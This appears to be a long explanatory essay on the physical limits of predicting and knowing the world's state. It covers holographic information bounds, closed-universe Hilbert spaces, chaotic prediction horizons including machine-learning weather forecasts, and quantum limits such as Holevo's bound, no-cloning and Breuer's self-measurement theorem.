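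A description of one thing can be short even when there are a great many alternatives to it. Davies, in *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, imagines a version of Laplace's demon limited to the universe's own resources, about 10¹²⁰ bits. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so a chain of 92 has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences. Davies concludes that the demon could not deduce from the laws of physics alone how proteins of about this length or longer behave. But writing down one such sequence takes only about 400 bits. Davies's limit applies to a demon that has to search through every possible protein. Working out how one protein folds may be hard, but it doesn't require examining all the other sequences.

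### If space is infinite or dark energy fades

These totals cover only the observable universe or the region inside the event horizon. Space may extend far beyond both, perhaps infinitely. If it is infinite and has roughly the same contents everywhere, its total entropy is also infinite, and a finite memory falls even further short of holding a complete description.

The simple form of the area bound fails in such a universe because entropy grows with volume and eventually exceeds the limit set by area. For the microwave background alone, this happens in a sphere about 2 × 10⁴⁴ light-years in radius. *Black holes and information theory* mentions another exception, an object that has fallen inside its own black hole. Its surface shrinks towards zero, but its entropy cannot decrease.

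Bousso proposed a version of the bound that covers both cases. It limits the entropy that light rays pass through between leaving a surface at right angles and beginning to spread apart. This entropy is at most a quarter of the surface's area. *The holographic principle* reports that the bound holds in every realistic case that physicists have examined.

A reasoner may not care about regions that can never affect it. Davies uses "universe" to mean the region that could in principle exchange information with one place, such as the Earth. If the density of dark energy (whatever makes the expansion of space speed up) stays constant, the event horizon remains, and Davies calculates that the universe will never contain more than about 10¹²² bits. With the universe defined this way, both the reasoner's memory and the world it has to describe are finite.

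Profumo and colleagues acknowledge that if dark energy fades, the horizon might be infinitely far away or not exist. In 2025, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, suggested that dark energy has been weakening, though the evidence was not conclusive. Without a horizon, a reasoner might be able to keep collecting matter and enlarging its memory forever. But it would also keep receiving light from places it had never seen, so the world it had to describe would grow along with its memory.

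## Whether gravity lets a part carry the information of the whole

The counting proof assumes that every combination of states of the memory and the rest of the world can occur. Quantum physics without gravity supports this assumption, because someone could in principle choose the state inside a region and the state outside it separately, as long as a thin gap lies between them. Physicists call this the split property. *Failure of the split property in gravity and the information paradox* (2021) argues that the property fails when gravity is included, because measurements near the edge of space are enough to determine the state of everything further in.

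If so, the interior adds no states of its own, and the world has only as many states as its outer region. That region therefore has enough states to carry the information of the whole.

### The trace that energy leaves outside

Everything with energy has gravity, and no container can block it. An astronomer can therefore work out a planet's mass from its moon's orbit, without knowing what is inside the planet.

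A similar law for the 12-cell row might require the memory to hold the number of 1s in cells 1 to 8. Only 256 of the 4,096 possible rows obey this law, one for each pattern in cells 1 to 8. The memory would always carry some information about those cells, even though nobody had recorded it. But most counts fit many patterns, and there are only nine possible counts, so a decoder working from the count could identify the pattern correctly in at most 9 of the 256 rows.

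In Einstein's theory of gravity, without quantum mechanics, measurements outside an object also don't fully determine what is inside it. The pull outside a round planet is the same whether its mass is spread evenly or concentrated in its core. *The holographic nature of null infinity* (Laddha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an expanding shell of radiation. Before the shell arrives, a distant observer can measure its total mass but can't tell when it will reach them.

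In quantum theory, the distant observer can also measure how the total energy is correlated with other quantities at the edge, and these correlations have no classical equivalent. *Quantum gravity tomography* (2018) describes a related case, a particle with two basic spin states, such as an electron. The particle's angular momentum leaves a trace in the distant gravitational field. An observer could work out the complete spin state by measuring this trace along three directions on many identically prepared particles. Measuring only the energy would not be enough for a particle in a combination of states with different energies.

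### Testing the whole world from its edge

*Holography without strings?* (2013) uses the name "holography of information" for the conjecture that the edge of space at a single moment contains all the information inside. The physicist Suvrat Raju and several co-workers have since argued for this conjecture in different kinds of space. Laddha and colleagues, including Raju, consider a universe that becomes flat far from all matter.

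The argument is easiest to follow if the universe has only one vacuum, or empty state. The vacuum has the lowest possible energy, so an observer at the edge can test whether the entire universe is empty by measuring its total energy. Measuring the total electric charge would not work, because positive and negative charges cancel, and infinitely many different states have a total charge of zero.

The proof also relies on the fact that mathematical operations near the edge can generate every state of the universe from the vacuum, though it might be impossible to perform these operations in a laboratory. They can reach every state because the energy has a minimum, which makes certain functions of time so smooth that if one is zero throughout a short interval, it must be zero at all times. If the edge operations missed some state, the functions describing it would have to be zero at all times,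 which is impossible.

A theorist can then combine the operations that generate a particular state with the test for emptiness to get a test for that state. So if two states of the universe differ anywhere, some measurement near the edge can distinguish them.

A flat universe has infinitely many vacua. Laddha and colleagues therefore assume that measurements at the edge can distinguish them and that operations there can turn any one into any other. Their result covers only massless particles, such as light and gravitational waves, and the observations take place infinitely far away in every direction. Nobody has a complete theory of quantum gravity in flat space, so they argue only that any theory satisfying their assumptions must store information this way.

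### From infinity to a ball and a small region

Real observers cannot go infinitely far away, so Gaddam and H (2024), in *Holography of Information in a Ball of Finite Radius*, ask whether measurements in a thin layer around a finite ball of space are enough to recover the information inside. They study a simple field with weak gravity, in states that differ only slightly from the vacuum. To a first approximation, correlations measured in the layer contain all the information available from correlations measured inside the ball. For an infinite class of these states, the result holds beyond the first approximation. It requires an empty layer where the observer can make the measurements. Gaddam and H expect that a black hole inside the ball would be extremely hard to decode.

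For some states, a part can carry the information of the whole even without gravity. If two states are each made by adding a finite number of disturbances to the vacuum, and they agree throughout even one small region, they must agree everywhere, because changing one place without affecting another takes an infinite combination of disturbances. So even without gravity, the independence of separate regions that the counting proof assumes depends on which states the world can be in.

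In the ball and in the flat universe, the part that carries the information surrounds the rest. This doesn't help a person or a computer, which sits in the middle with the universe around it. *Holography of information in de Sitter space* (Chakraborty, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2023) studies a case more like a reasoner's position. De Sitter space is a model of a universe whose expansion keeps speeding up, as ours does. In a talk about this work, Raju explained that in a very large closed universe of this kind, correlations in an arbitrarily small region are enough to determine the state of the whole universe. This works because every allowed state shares the symmetries of a particular vacuum. But theorists define these correlations only after choosing coordinates for the universe, so an observer with instruments in one small region may have no way to measure them.

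### How precise the measurements would have to be

An observer at the edge would need exponentially many measurements to determine the complete state, so they would need many copies of the system or a very long time. Geng, Jafferis and colleagues (2025) consider an easier task in *The Fate of Information Localizability and Holography in Quantum Gravity*. A particle appears in the middle of an empty universe, and an observer near the edge tries to detect it before any signal from it could arrive. They use anti-de Sitter space, a model universe that, unlike ours, has an outer boundary.

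The observer measures the product of the total energy and a field at the edge. The average of this product is zero if the universe is empty but not if the universe contains the particle. Geng and colleagues calculate that the observer can detect the particle with a probability close to 1. The method could also distinguish between different types of particles with the same mass, which measuring the energy alone could not do.

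Finding out more about the particle is much harder. In one numerical example, the variance of the measured product is more than 2,688 times the square of its average, so the typical scatter is over 50 times the average. To find the average to within 10 per cent, an observer would need about 270,000 measurements, each on a fresh copy of the universe, but has only one universe to measure.

Measuring the total energy also disturbs the system. It shifts time at the edge relative to time in the interior by an unpredictable amount, and a more precise measurement tends to cause a larger shift. If the shift is large enough, the particle will already have reached the edge, where the observer could have detected it in the ordinary way.

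The method can fail completely in a universe that contains enough matter. Geng and colleagues show that someone could then define a change relative to the surrounding matter, much as people describe a place by its landmarks, so that the observer's measurements don't detect it. If the matter is sparse, the method still works some of the time. Our universe has plenty of matter that could serve this purpose, so the results for empty space may have little bearing on it. However, these calculations use perturbation theory, which starts from a simple case and adds small corrections. The information might still be at the edge in effects too small for such calculations to include.

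Donnelly and Giddings (2018), in *Gravitational splitting at first order*, had already challenged the claim for weak gravity. They found a way to place quantum information in a region so that, to leading order, measurements outside it reveal only a few totals, such as energy, momentum and angular momentum. Raju and his co-workers rely on correlations between the total energy and other quantities, so the disagreement is partly about how much more these correlations reveal.

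Laddha and colleagues accept that nobody could in practice read a sealed box of qubits by measuring the gravity around it, and that the box would have to be opened. Flipping an electron's spin in a 1-tesla magnetic field changes its energy by about 2 × 10⁻²³ joules. Over the age of the universe, the gravity of that much energy would move an object one metre from it by less than the width of a proton.

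### A universe with only one state

Other calculations suggest that a closed universe has no information to store. Space in such a universe has no edge, and a traveller who keeps going straight may return to the starting point, as on the surface of the Earth.

The number of dimensions in a system's Hilbert space is the number of quantum states that a perfect measurement could tell apart. A qubit's Hilbert space has two dimensions, so a qubit can store one bit. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cosmic Paradox Reveals the Awful Consequence of an Observer-Free Universe*, Juan Maldacena, Ying Zhao and two colleagues developed a formula for the information in black holes in 2019. Maldacena applied it to a closed universe and found a Hilbert space with one dimension, which can store log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Donald Marolf and Henry Maxfield then got the same answer for small "baby universes".

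One argument for this result is that if the area of a region's boundary limits the information it can hold, a closed universe, which has no boundary, can hold none. Another is that the black-hole formula implies that a closed universe cannot be entangled with anything outside it. Any system with two or more states could be entangled with another system, so a closed universe must have only one state.

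Franken (2024), in *de Sitter Connectivity from Holographic Entanglement*, gives a third argument, about what can be measured. De Sitter space is so symmetrical that no place or moment differs from any other, and the theory contains nothing to measure until a theorist adds an observer with a clock.

A complete description of a universe with only one possible state would take no memory. But it couldn't specify which books are on a desk, because the desk could have held different ones, and that would require more than one possible state. The physicist Edgar Shaghoulian told Quanta that his desk has infinitely many states.

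### Putting an observer into the calculation

In a 2023 essay, Shaghoulian compared closed universes with topological field theories, which mathematicians use to study shapes. Such a theory can also have only one state for a whole space, but it has more once the space is divided into parts. He suggested that an observer might divide a closed universe in the same way.

Two groups developed this idea in early 2025. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao treated the observer as a classical object with its own boundary. Abdalla, Antonini, Iliesiu and Levine changed the rules of the gravitational path integral, a sum over possible shapes of spacetime. Both approaches again gave the universe many states. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) notes that the number of states depends partly on the observer's own entropy, a limit it calls seemingly ad hoc.

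Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao estimate that the world as an observer experiences it has roughly e^S states, where S is the observer's entropy in units of k. That is about as many states as the observer has. Specifying one of them would still take far more information than a person can remember, because the entropy includes all the observer's matter. Seventy kilograms of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 3 × 10²⁸ bits, while Sagan estimated that a brain's memory holds at most 10¹⁴ bits.

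Zhao (2026), in *It from Bit*, resolves the puzzle without changing the path integral's rules. She thinks there may be many possible closed universes, each of which, seen from outside, amounts to a set of numbers. Ordinary statistics is enough to describe the collection, and those statistics contain everything needed to reconstruct the quantum mechanics that an observer finds inside one of the universes. In her one-dimensional toy model, a single parameter sets how many states the observer can distinguish. She says earlier attempts, including her own, confused the outside description with the inside one. On this view, an intellect like the one Laplace imagined, standing outside a closed universe, would have no quantum mechanics of that universe to work with.

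Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, calculate what observers should expect to see next, given what they have already seen. The one-state result would normally make such predictions fluctuate wildly. They show that having access to only part of the universe suppresses these fluctuations, and their framework depends on this limited access to make reliable predictions.

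*Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) studied a closed universe that forms a membrane, or brane, in a higher-dimensional space. In a preliminary analysis, the paper found that this universe must have more than one state because the model already contains something that acts as an observer.

The one-state result may still be an artefact of the methods. Theorists can define the path integral precisely in models with one or two dimensions, but it may not be well defined in a universe like ours. Zhao calls this perhaps the weakest point of her approach. Researchers on all sides told Quanta that they don't know the full solution and that a new argument might make the paradox disappear.

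### What a reasoner would still have to store

Even if a reasoner could make all the measurements that holography of information requires, it would still have to write down the results, and the storage limit applies to that record wherever it took the measurements.

The de Sitter result doesn't seem to avoid this, even if the small region is the reasoner's own memory. The exact quantum state of the memory and the space around it might already fix the state of the universe, but a reasoner reads its memory by checking which switches are on or which marks are on the page, and these give only a coarse description of the region. The rest of the information would be in correlations far too fine for the reasoner to detect.

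The counting proof can apply to the readable marks alone. It then assumes only that the same marks can occur in many different worlds, and none of these results gives a reason to doubt that. For example, a notebook could contain exactly the same words whether a distant star has seven planets or eight.

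## How precisely the present must be known to predict a chaotic system

No instrument measures anything exactly, so every prediction based on measurements starts with an error. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, scientists before the nineteenth century took for granted that a nearly correct starting state gives a nearly correct forecast. In a chaotic system, the forecast stays nearly correct only for a while, because small errors grow exponentially.

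### How an error grows

If a forecaster's starting data contain a small error ε, the error in a chaotic system after a time t is about ε × e^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If the forecaster can accept an error of up to Δ, the forecast is good for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This time is the prediction horizon. Making the starting data ten times as precise does not make it ten times as long. It adds a fixed amount of time, (ln 10)/λ, however long the horizon already was. Each further stretch of time therefore costs the same number of extra digits, and the bits needed for each measured quantity grow in proportion to the horizon.

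One simple chaotic law doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every tick and drops any whole part. In binary, doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so 0.01101 becomes 0.1101 and then 0.101. Any error also doubles, so predicting one tick further with the same precision requires knowing one more digit of the starting number. Someone who knows only the first ten digits can't predict any digit of the number after ten ticks. Under the original law of the 12-cell row, by contrast, one wrong digit at the start leaves exactly one wrong digit at every later tick.

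Errors can also grow without chaos. Del Santo (2020), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, adapts an example from the physicist Max Born, in which a particle bounces between two walls. If the walls are a metre apart and the particle's speed is uncertain by a billionth of a metre per second, the particle could be anywhere between them after a billion seconds, or about 32 years. One more digit of precision in the speed extends that time to about 320 years, because the error grows only in proportion to time.

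### The solar system

The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows about tenfold every 10 million years, so it reaches 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. To predict the orbit 10 million years further ahead, astronomers would have to know the Earth's position today to within 1.5 metres.

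If astronomers could measure a planet's position to within one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, they could predict its motion for about 460 million years, a tenth of the solar system's present age.

For a system with few parts, such precise data would be easy to store but hard to obtain. The positions and velocities of the eight planets are 48 numbers, and storing them to 46 decimal digits each would take about 7,300 bits, less than a kilobyte. But at this precision, data on the planets alone would not be enough, because asteroids and passing stars also disturb their orbits.

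### Three black holes

*Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) measured how much precision different chaotic systems require. The researchers simulated three bodies of equal mass that start at rest and fall towards each other under Newton's law of gravity. Usually, after a period of complicated motion, one body escapes and the other two stay in orbit around each other. The researchers then reversed all the velocities and ran the simulation backwards. Newton's law works equally well in both directions, so the bodies return to their starting positions if the calculation is precise enough. Otherwise, rounding errors grow until the bodies end up somewhere else.

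They ran this test from 1,212 starting arrangements, tightening the error tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷⁰. The longest run took a month. At roughly the precision of an ordinary computer, about half the systems failed to return. Each further digit of precision reduced the share of failures by only about 6 per cent, so a few systems still failed at the tightest tolerance.

For three black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.3 light-years) apart, one Planck length is about 10⁻⁵¹ of the distance between them. At that precision, up to 5 per cent of the systems would still fail. Boekholt and colleagues call these systems fundamentally unpredictable. That label is justified only if positions have no definite value below the Planck length, which nobody has established.

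These black holes had no overall rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) found that rotation raised the unpredictable share to about 30 per cent, partly because rotating systems last longer and give errors more time to grow. They had expected rotation to make the systems less chaotic by keeping the bodies apart. For trios of dust grains, the unpredictable share was about half, because a Planck-length error needs less amplification to reach the size of a smaller system.

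Other trios are not sensitive at all. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations in which neighbouring starting arrangements differed by as little as 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at that scale, there were regular regions among the chaotic ones. If a system starts inside a regular region, a tiny error does not change the outcome.

### The pull of distant objects

A forecaster who knows a chaotic system perfectly must also know the outside influences on it. In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry estimated how soon very weak influences matter. When one billiard ball hits another, the curved surfaces magnify any error in direction, typically by a factor of 10 or more. After about nine collisions, the forecaster would have to account for the gravity of a person standing near the table. Air molecules travel much farther between collisions, relative to their size, than billiard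 balls do, so they magnify errors faster. Berry calculated that after about 56 collisions, which take roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, a molecule's path depends on the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe.

Boekholt and Portegies Zwart give a formula for the same effect on three large bodies. It implies that one ordinary star at the edge of the observable universe disturbs the three black holes about 10¹⁴ times as much as a shift of one Planck length would.

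A kilobyte may be enough to describe the planets, but a long forecast of a chaotic system eventually requires data about everything whose gravity affects it. These data add more to the storage needed than the extra digits of precision do. To predict one small part of the world far enough ahead, a reasoner therefore needs a precise description of much of the rest.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

In ordinary chaos, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like by knowing the present state to enough digits. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a model of this kind in 1963. In 1969 he proposed that some fluids cannot be predicted beyond a finite time, however small the nonzero error in the starting state.

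Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the reasoning. A storm system contains clouds, the clouds contain eddies, and the eddies contain smaller eddies. Errors grow faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict storms 7 days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model follow smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. The total is

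7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

After six halvings, the horizon is about 13.9 days and the grid has 4,096 times as many columns of boxes. Further halvings, however many, would add less than three hours in total.

In Lorenz's model, the horizon was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to this model is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence. The distribution matters because the sum is finite only if small eddies have enough energy to turn over quickly.

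Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, examine an apparent contradiction between Lorenz's limit and exact mathematical results for two-dimensional flow, in which a small enough starting error allows a forecast arbitrarily far ahead. The two agree once viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, is taken into account. Viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, so the series of ever faster motions ends. A forecaster who could measure down to that scale would face ordinary chaos, where more precise measurements extend the forecast, but only slightly. If errors at that scale doubled every second, one more day of forecast would require 86,400 extra bits for every measured quantity.

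Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe three-dimensional fluids, have Lorenz's property. But *The real butterfly effect* (2014) cites evidence from simulations and real forecasts that the atmosphere behaves this way when the starting errors are much smaller than weather systems but much larger than the eddies that viscosity smooths out.

Researchers also disagree about Lorenz's famous butterfly. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that its flap in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out such a small motion. Palmer (2024), in his own *Butterfly effects*, answers that their model is plausible but proves nothing, and that recent work suggests even the motions of single molecules may matter.

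### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

The usual estimate of two weeks for how far ahead weather can be predicted predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. It comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

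Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere to bring GraphCast's forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the errors such records normally contain, and they reduced the squared error of the ten-day forecast by 86 per cent on average.

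With 32-bit numbers, the method worked for about 14 days, after which the necessary adjustments became too fine to store at that precision. Using 64-bit numbers for 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim produced forecasts that were useful for 27.5 days and had some skill for 33. The longer forecasts needed more digits, as the horizon formula implies. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns must be predictable for at least this long.

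Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have compensated for errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by 21 per cent at four days, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

Models of this kind also seem to lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit depends. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that produce sets of possible forecasts, and found that all four struggled to reproduce this growth.

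*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 24-hour version, tiny errors grow slowly and forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, they grow almost as fast as in physics-based models, and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, since each step adds a small error. But the paper reports the same pattern in a simpler system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step behaved more like the real system but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse.

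These results support the view that a simplified model can be enough. A model can learn the average effect of small motions without tracking them, which avoids their fast-growing errors. The results also weaken the case for a 30-day horizon, because those errors may still grow quickly in the atmosphere even if they are absent from the model.

Vonich and Hakim now doubt that their earlier result is evidence of a longer limit, because some of the success may come from overfitting, meaning that the method fitted the details of one known stretch of weather. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch. The error fell by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting state, so one cannot tell from a good fit whether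 the starting state or the model was wrong. About two weeks remains the better-supported limit for predicting day-to-day weather, though large-scale patterns may be predictable for longer.

### Whether the missing digits exist

Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, question whether the digits a forecaster lacks exist at all. They argue that classical physics is deterministic only if every quantity has an exact value with infinitely many digits, an assumption they call the principle of infinite precision. Almost all such numbers contain infinite information, because no finite program can generate their digits. But the Bekenstein bound implies that a finite volume holds only finite information. They conclude that physical quantities do not have infinitely precise values, so the future of a chaotic system is not determined by its present state.

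In their alternative, a quantity has a finite number of definite digits. Later digits have only a tendency to be 0 or 1, and become definite as time passes. The equations of motion stay the same, and the predictions match those of ordinary classical physics in every practical test.

However, finite information does not by itself make the future open. The number π has infinitely many digits, but a short program generates them all. Fractions such as 1/3 also have finite descriptions. Del Santo and Gisin reject a physics limited to fractions, partly because the diagonal of a unit square would then have no permissible length. They also regard it as rather ad hoc to keep only computable numbers, such as π, and replace the rest with random ones. These objections do not show that a world limited to either kind of number is impossible. If its starting values were computable and its laws deterministic,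 its future could be settled without infinite information.

Applying the Bekenstein bound to classical physics is also odd. The bound has Planck's constant in its denominator, so it becomes infinite in a purely classical world, where the constant is zero. Besides, the bound limits how many states anyone could tell apart, so someone who believes in exact values can say that a particle has an exact position without saying that it stores a readable record of it.

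Del Santo and Gisin acknowledge another difficulty, which is explaining how and when an open digit becomes definite. This resembles the problem of explaining why a quantum measurement has a single outcome. They also accept that no experiment can decide whether the world is deterministic. Their argument shows that classical equations do not require a settled future, but it does not show that the future is open.

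### A state known from a rule

Chaos magnifies errors, so it doesn't affect a forecast that starts with none. Under the doubling law, a number that starts at exactly 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Someone who knows the starting value exactly can predict the value after a billion ticks, but someone who has measured it as 0.333 will predict 0.992 after only ten ticks, when the true value is 1/3.

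A reasoner could know the whole world's state in this way if the world had a short exact description and the reasoner had found it. Chaos doesn't rule out such a description of a regular world, but it does make the description harder to use. Suppose the number starts at √2 − 1, which is also easy to define but has binary digits that never settle into a repeating pattern. To find the leading digit after a million ticks, a reasoner has to work out the million-and-first binary digit of √2 − 1, and the usual methods need enough memory to hold about a million digits.

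Chaos strengthens the storage argument for a reasoner that relies on measurements. A coarse record that describes today well enough may be useless for predicting next month, and each extension of the forecast requires more digits about more of the world. If Lorenz was right about the weather, no realistic number of digits is enough to predict it beyond a few weeks.

### How quantum mechanics changes the picture

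Quantum mechanics rules out perfect data about positions and velocities. In classical physics, a particle's state is a point with an exact position and momentum, but in quantum physics, as Del Santo explains, it occupies a region no smaller than a size set by Planck's constant. For a billiard ball of 170 grams that rolls for a second between collisions, the resulting uncertainty in position is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. If each collision multiplies this uncertainty by 10, it reaches the size of the ball after about 15 collisions.

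The wave function does not behave chaotically in this sense. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, points out that the Schrödinger equation is linear, so an error in the wave function stays the same size. Two wave functions that overlap by 99 per cent today will still overlap by 99 per cent in a million years. Billiard balls can still behave chaotically, because a small error in a ball's position is already a large error in the wave function. Two balls a nanometre apart, each with a position definite to within 10⁻¹⁷ metres, have wave functions that hardly overlap.

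An intellect outside the world that knew the world's wave function could predict the later wave function without any trouble from chaos. Vastola argues that a predictor inside the world lacks this advantage because it cannot observe the wave function directly and has to measure quantities like position and speed. Even if someone gave it the correct wave function, it could check its prediction only by making a measurement, which would change the wave function it had predicted.

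## How much an observer can learn about a quantum state

An observer cannot read off a wave function, because a measurement reveals very little of it. The spin of an electron is the simplest example. Its state corresponds to a direction in space, specified by two numbers, like the latitude and longitude of a point on a globe. In principle, a sender could encode an encyclopedia in the digits of the latitude. But a receiver who measures the spin has to choose an axis, and can only get "up" or "down" along it. The measurement leaves the spin pointing in the direction of the result, which erases the original digits.

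### Describing qubits and reading them

The state of n qubits assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. Each complex number consists of two real numbers, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ real numbers in all. Two of these are not free. The squares of the real numbers must add up to 1, because they give probabilities, and rotating all the amplitudes by the same angle makes no observable difference. Describing the state therefore takes

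2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

real numbers. One qubit needs 2. Fifty qubits need about 2.25 × 10¹⁵, which would fill about 18 petabytes at ordinary computer precision.

In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that if a sender encodes a message in n qubits, no measurement can give the receiver more than n bits of information about the message. A receiver who already holds n other qubits entangled with these can learn up to 2n bits, but only by measuring all 2n qubits.

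A memory of 50 qubits has the same capacity as 50 ordinary switches, so the counting proof also applies to a reasoner whose memory is made of qubits.

### Why copying does not help

William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. If one could, the receiver could make a trillion copies of the electron's spin state, measure them along different axes, and work out the spin's direction precisely.

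The proof uses the linearity of the Schrödinger equation. Suppose a machine copies 0 correctly, producing 00, and copies 1 correctly, producing 11. Given an equal superposition of 0 and 1, a linear machine must produce an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Measuring the two qubits then always gives matching digits. Two real copies of the superposition would be independent, so their digits would differ half the time. The machine therefore fails to copy this state. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can still make any number of examples of it by repeating the preparation.

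*Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?* (Busch, 1996) reviews proofs that nobody can measure the state of an individual system. Even an observer who knows that the state is one of two possibilities cannot always determine which. If a photon is equally likely to have either of two polarisations 45 degrees apart, the best possible measurement identifies the right one only about 85 per cent of the time.

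Physicists can reconstruct a quantum state if they have many systems prepared in the same way. For a qubit, they can measure 10,000 copies along each of three perpendicular axes, which gives each component of the direction that describes the qubit's state to within about 0.01. As *Undecidable classical properties of observers* notes, the precision depends in principle only on how many results they collect.

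The number of examples they need grows very quickly with the number of qubits. A good measure of success is the overlap between the estimated state and the true one, which is the probability that a system in the true state would pass a test for the estimated state. With N examples of a completely unknown state of n qubits, the highest average overlap that any measurement can achieve is

(N + 1)/(N + 2ⁿ).

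This formula applies to pure states, which are those described by a single wave function. For one qubit, a single example gives an overlap of two-thirds, and 98 examples give 99 per cent. For 50 qubits, a single example gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 10¹⁷ examples, but there is only one example of the whole world.

### Breuer's theorem

Holevo's bound and the no-cloning theorem also apply to an observer who stands outside the system. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a limit that applies only to an observer inside it. The argument has four steps:

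1. Each state of the whole system fixes the state of the observer within it.
2. The observer's result is part of the observer's own state after the measurement, such as the position of a pointer or the contents of a memory.
3. If two states of the whole agree on the observer, the observer has the same result in both and cannot tell them apart.
4. If some states of the whole differ only outside the observer, there is at least one such pair.

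Breuer showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance.

In the 12-cell row, 00000000 0110 and 11111111 0110 have the same memory, 0110, so the reasoner cannot tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same explanation for classical systems in general: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. This part of the theorem is closely related to the counting proof.

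The theorem allows an observer to be exactly right about some states. If a six-cell memory has copied the other six cells, it correctly describes the whole row. But its six digits would be the same if the copying had failed, so the observer has to know from some other source that the copying worked.

Quantum mechanics adds a further limit. In classical physics, the exact states of the parts add up to the exact state of the whole. In quantum physics, two systems can be entangled, and their joint state then contains information that neither part has on its own. Suppose one qubit belongs to the observer's memory and another is outside. They could be in any of these conditions:

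| Joint condition | Results along the original axis | Results along a suitable perpendicular axis |
|---|---|---|
| 00 plus 11, in superposition | always agree | always agree |
| 00 minus 11, in superposition | always agree | always disagree |
| Either 00 or 11, chosen by a coin toss | always agree | agree half the time |

In all three conditions, measuring the memory qubit alone gives either result with equal probability, whichever axis is used. An outside physicist with many such pairs can tell the conditions apart by measuring both qubits along the perpendicular axis. The observer cannot do this, because the measurement has to include the observer's own memory. This is Breuer's corollary that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system.

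A superposition has interference terms, which a coin toss lacks. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, concludes that a measuring device cannot determine whether the joint state of itself and the object it measures has these terms, and may systematically misidentify a superposition as a coin toss. Observing a definite result therefore does not prove that the wave function has collapsed.

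*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes this conclusion. If a coin toss decides each case, the memory is in a definite state each time, either 0 or 1. With a superposition, it is in the same indefinite state each time. The paper argues that an observer could therefore tell the difference by examining a series of cases one by one instead of just collecting statistics. The two series do differ, but checking the memory qubits gives every possible list of 0s and 1s the same probability in both, so the observer seems to have no way to detect the difference.

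Some physicists assume that self-measurement is impossible. In relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation developed by Carlo Rovelli, a system has properties only in relation to other systems. Rovelli has appealed to impossibility theorems to argue that a system cannot measure itself, but *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) adopts this as an axiom because critics have questioned whether the theorems apply. *Intelligent qubits* (2026) also requires measurements to come from outside, on the grounds that self-measurement leads to paradoxes of self-reference, though Breuer's four steps do not depend on a paradox.

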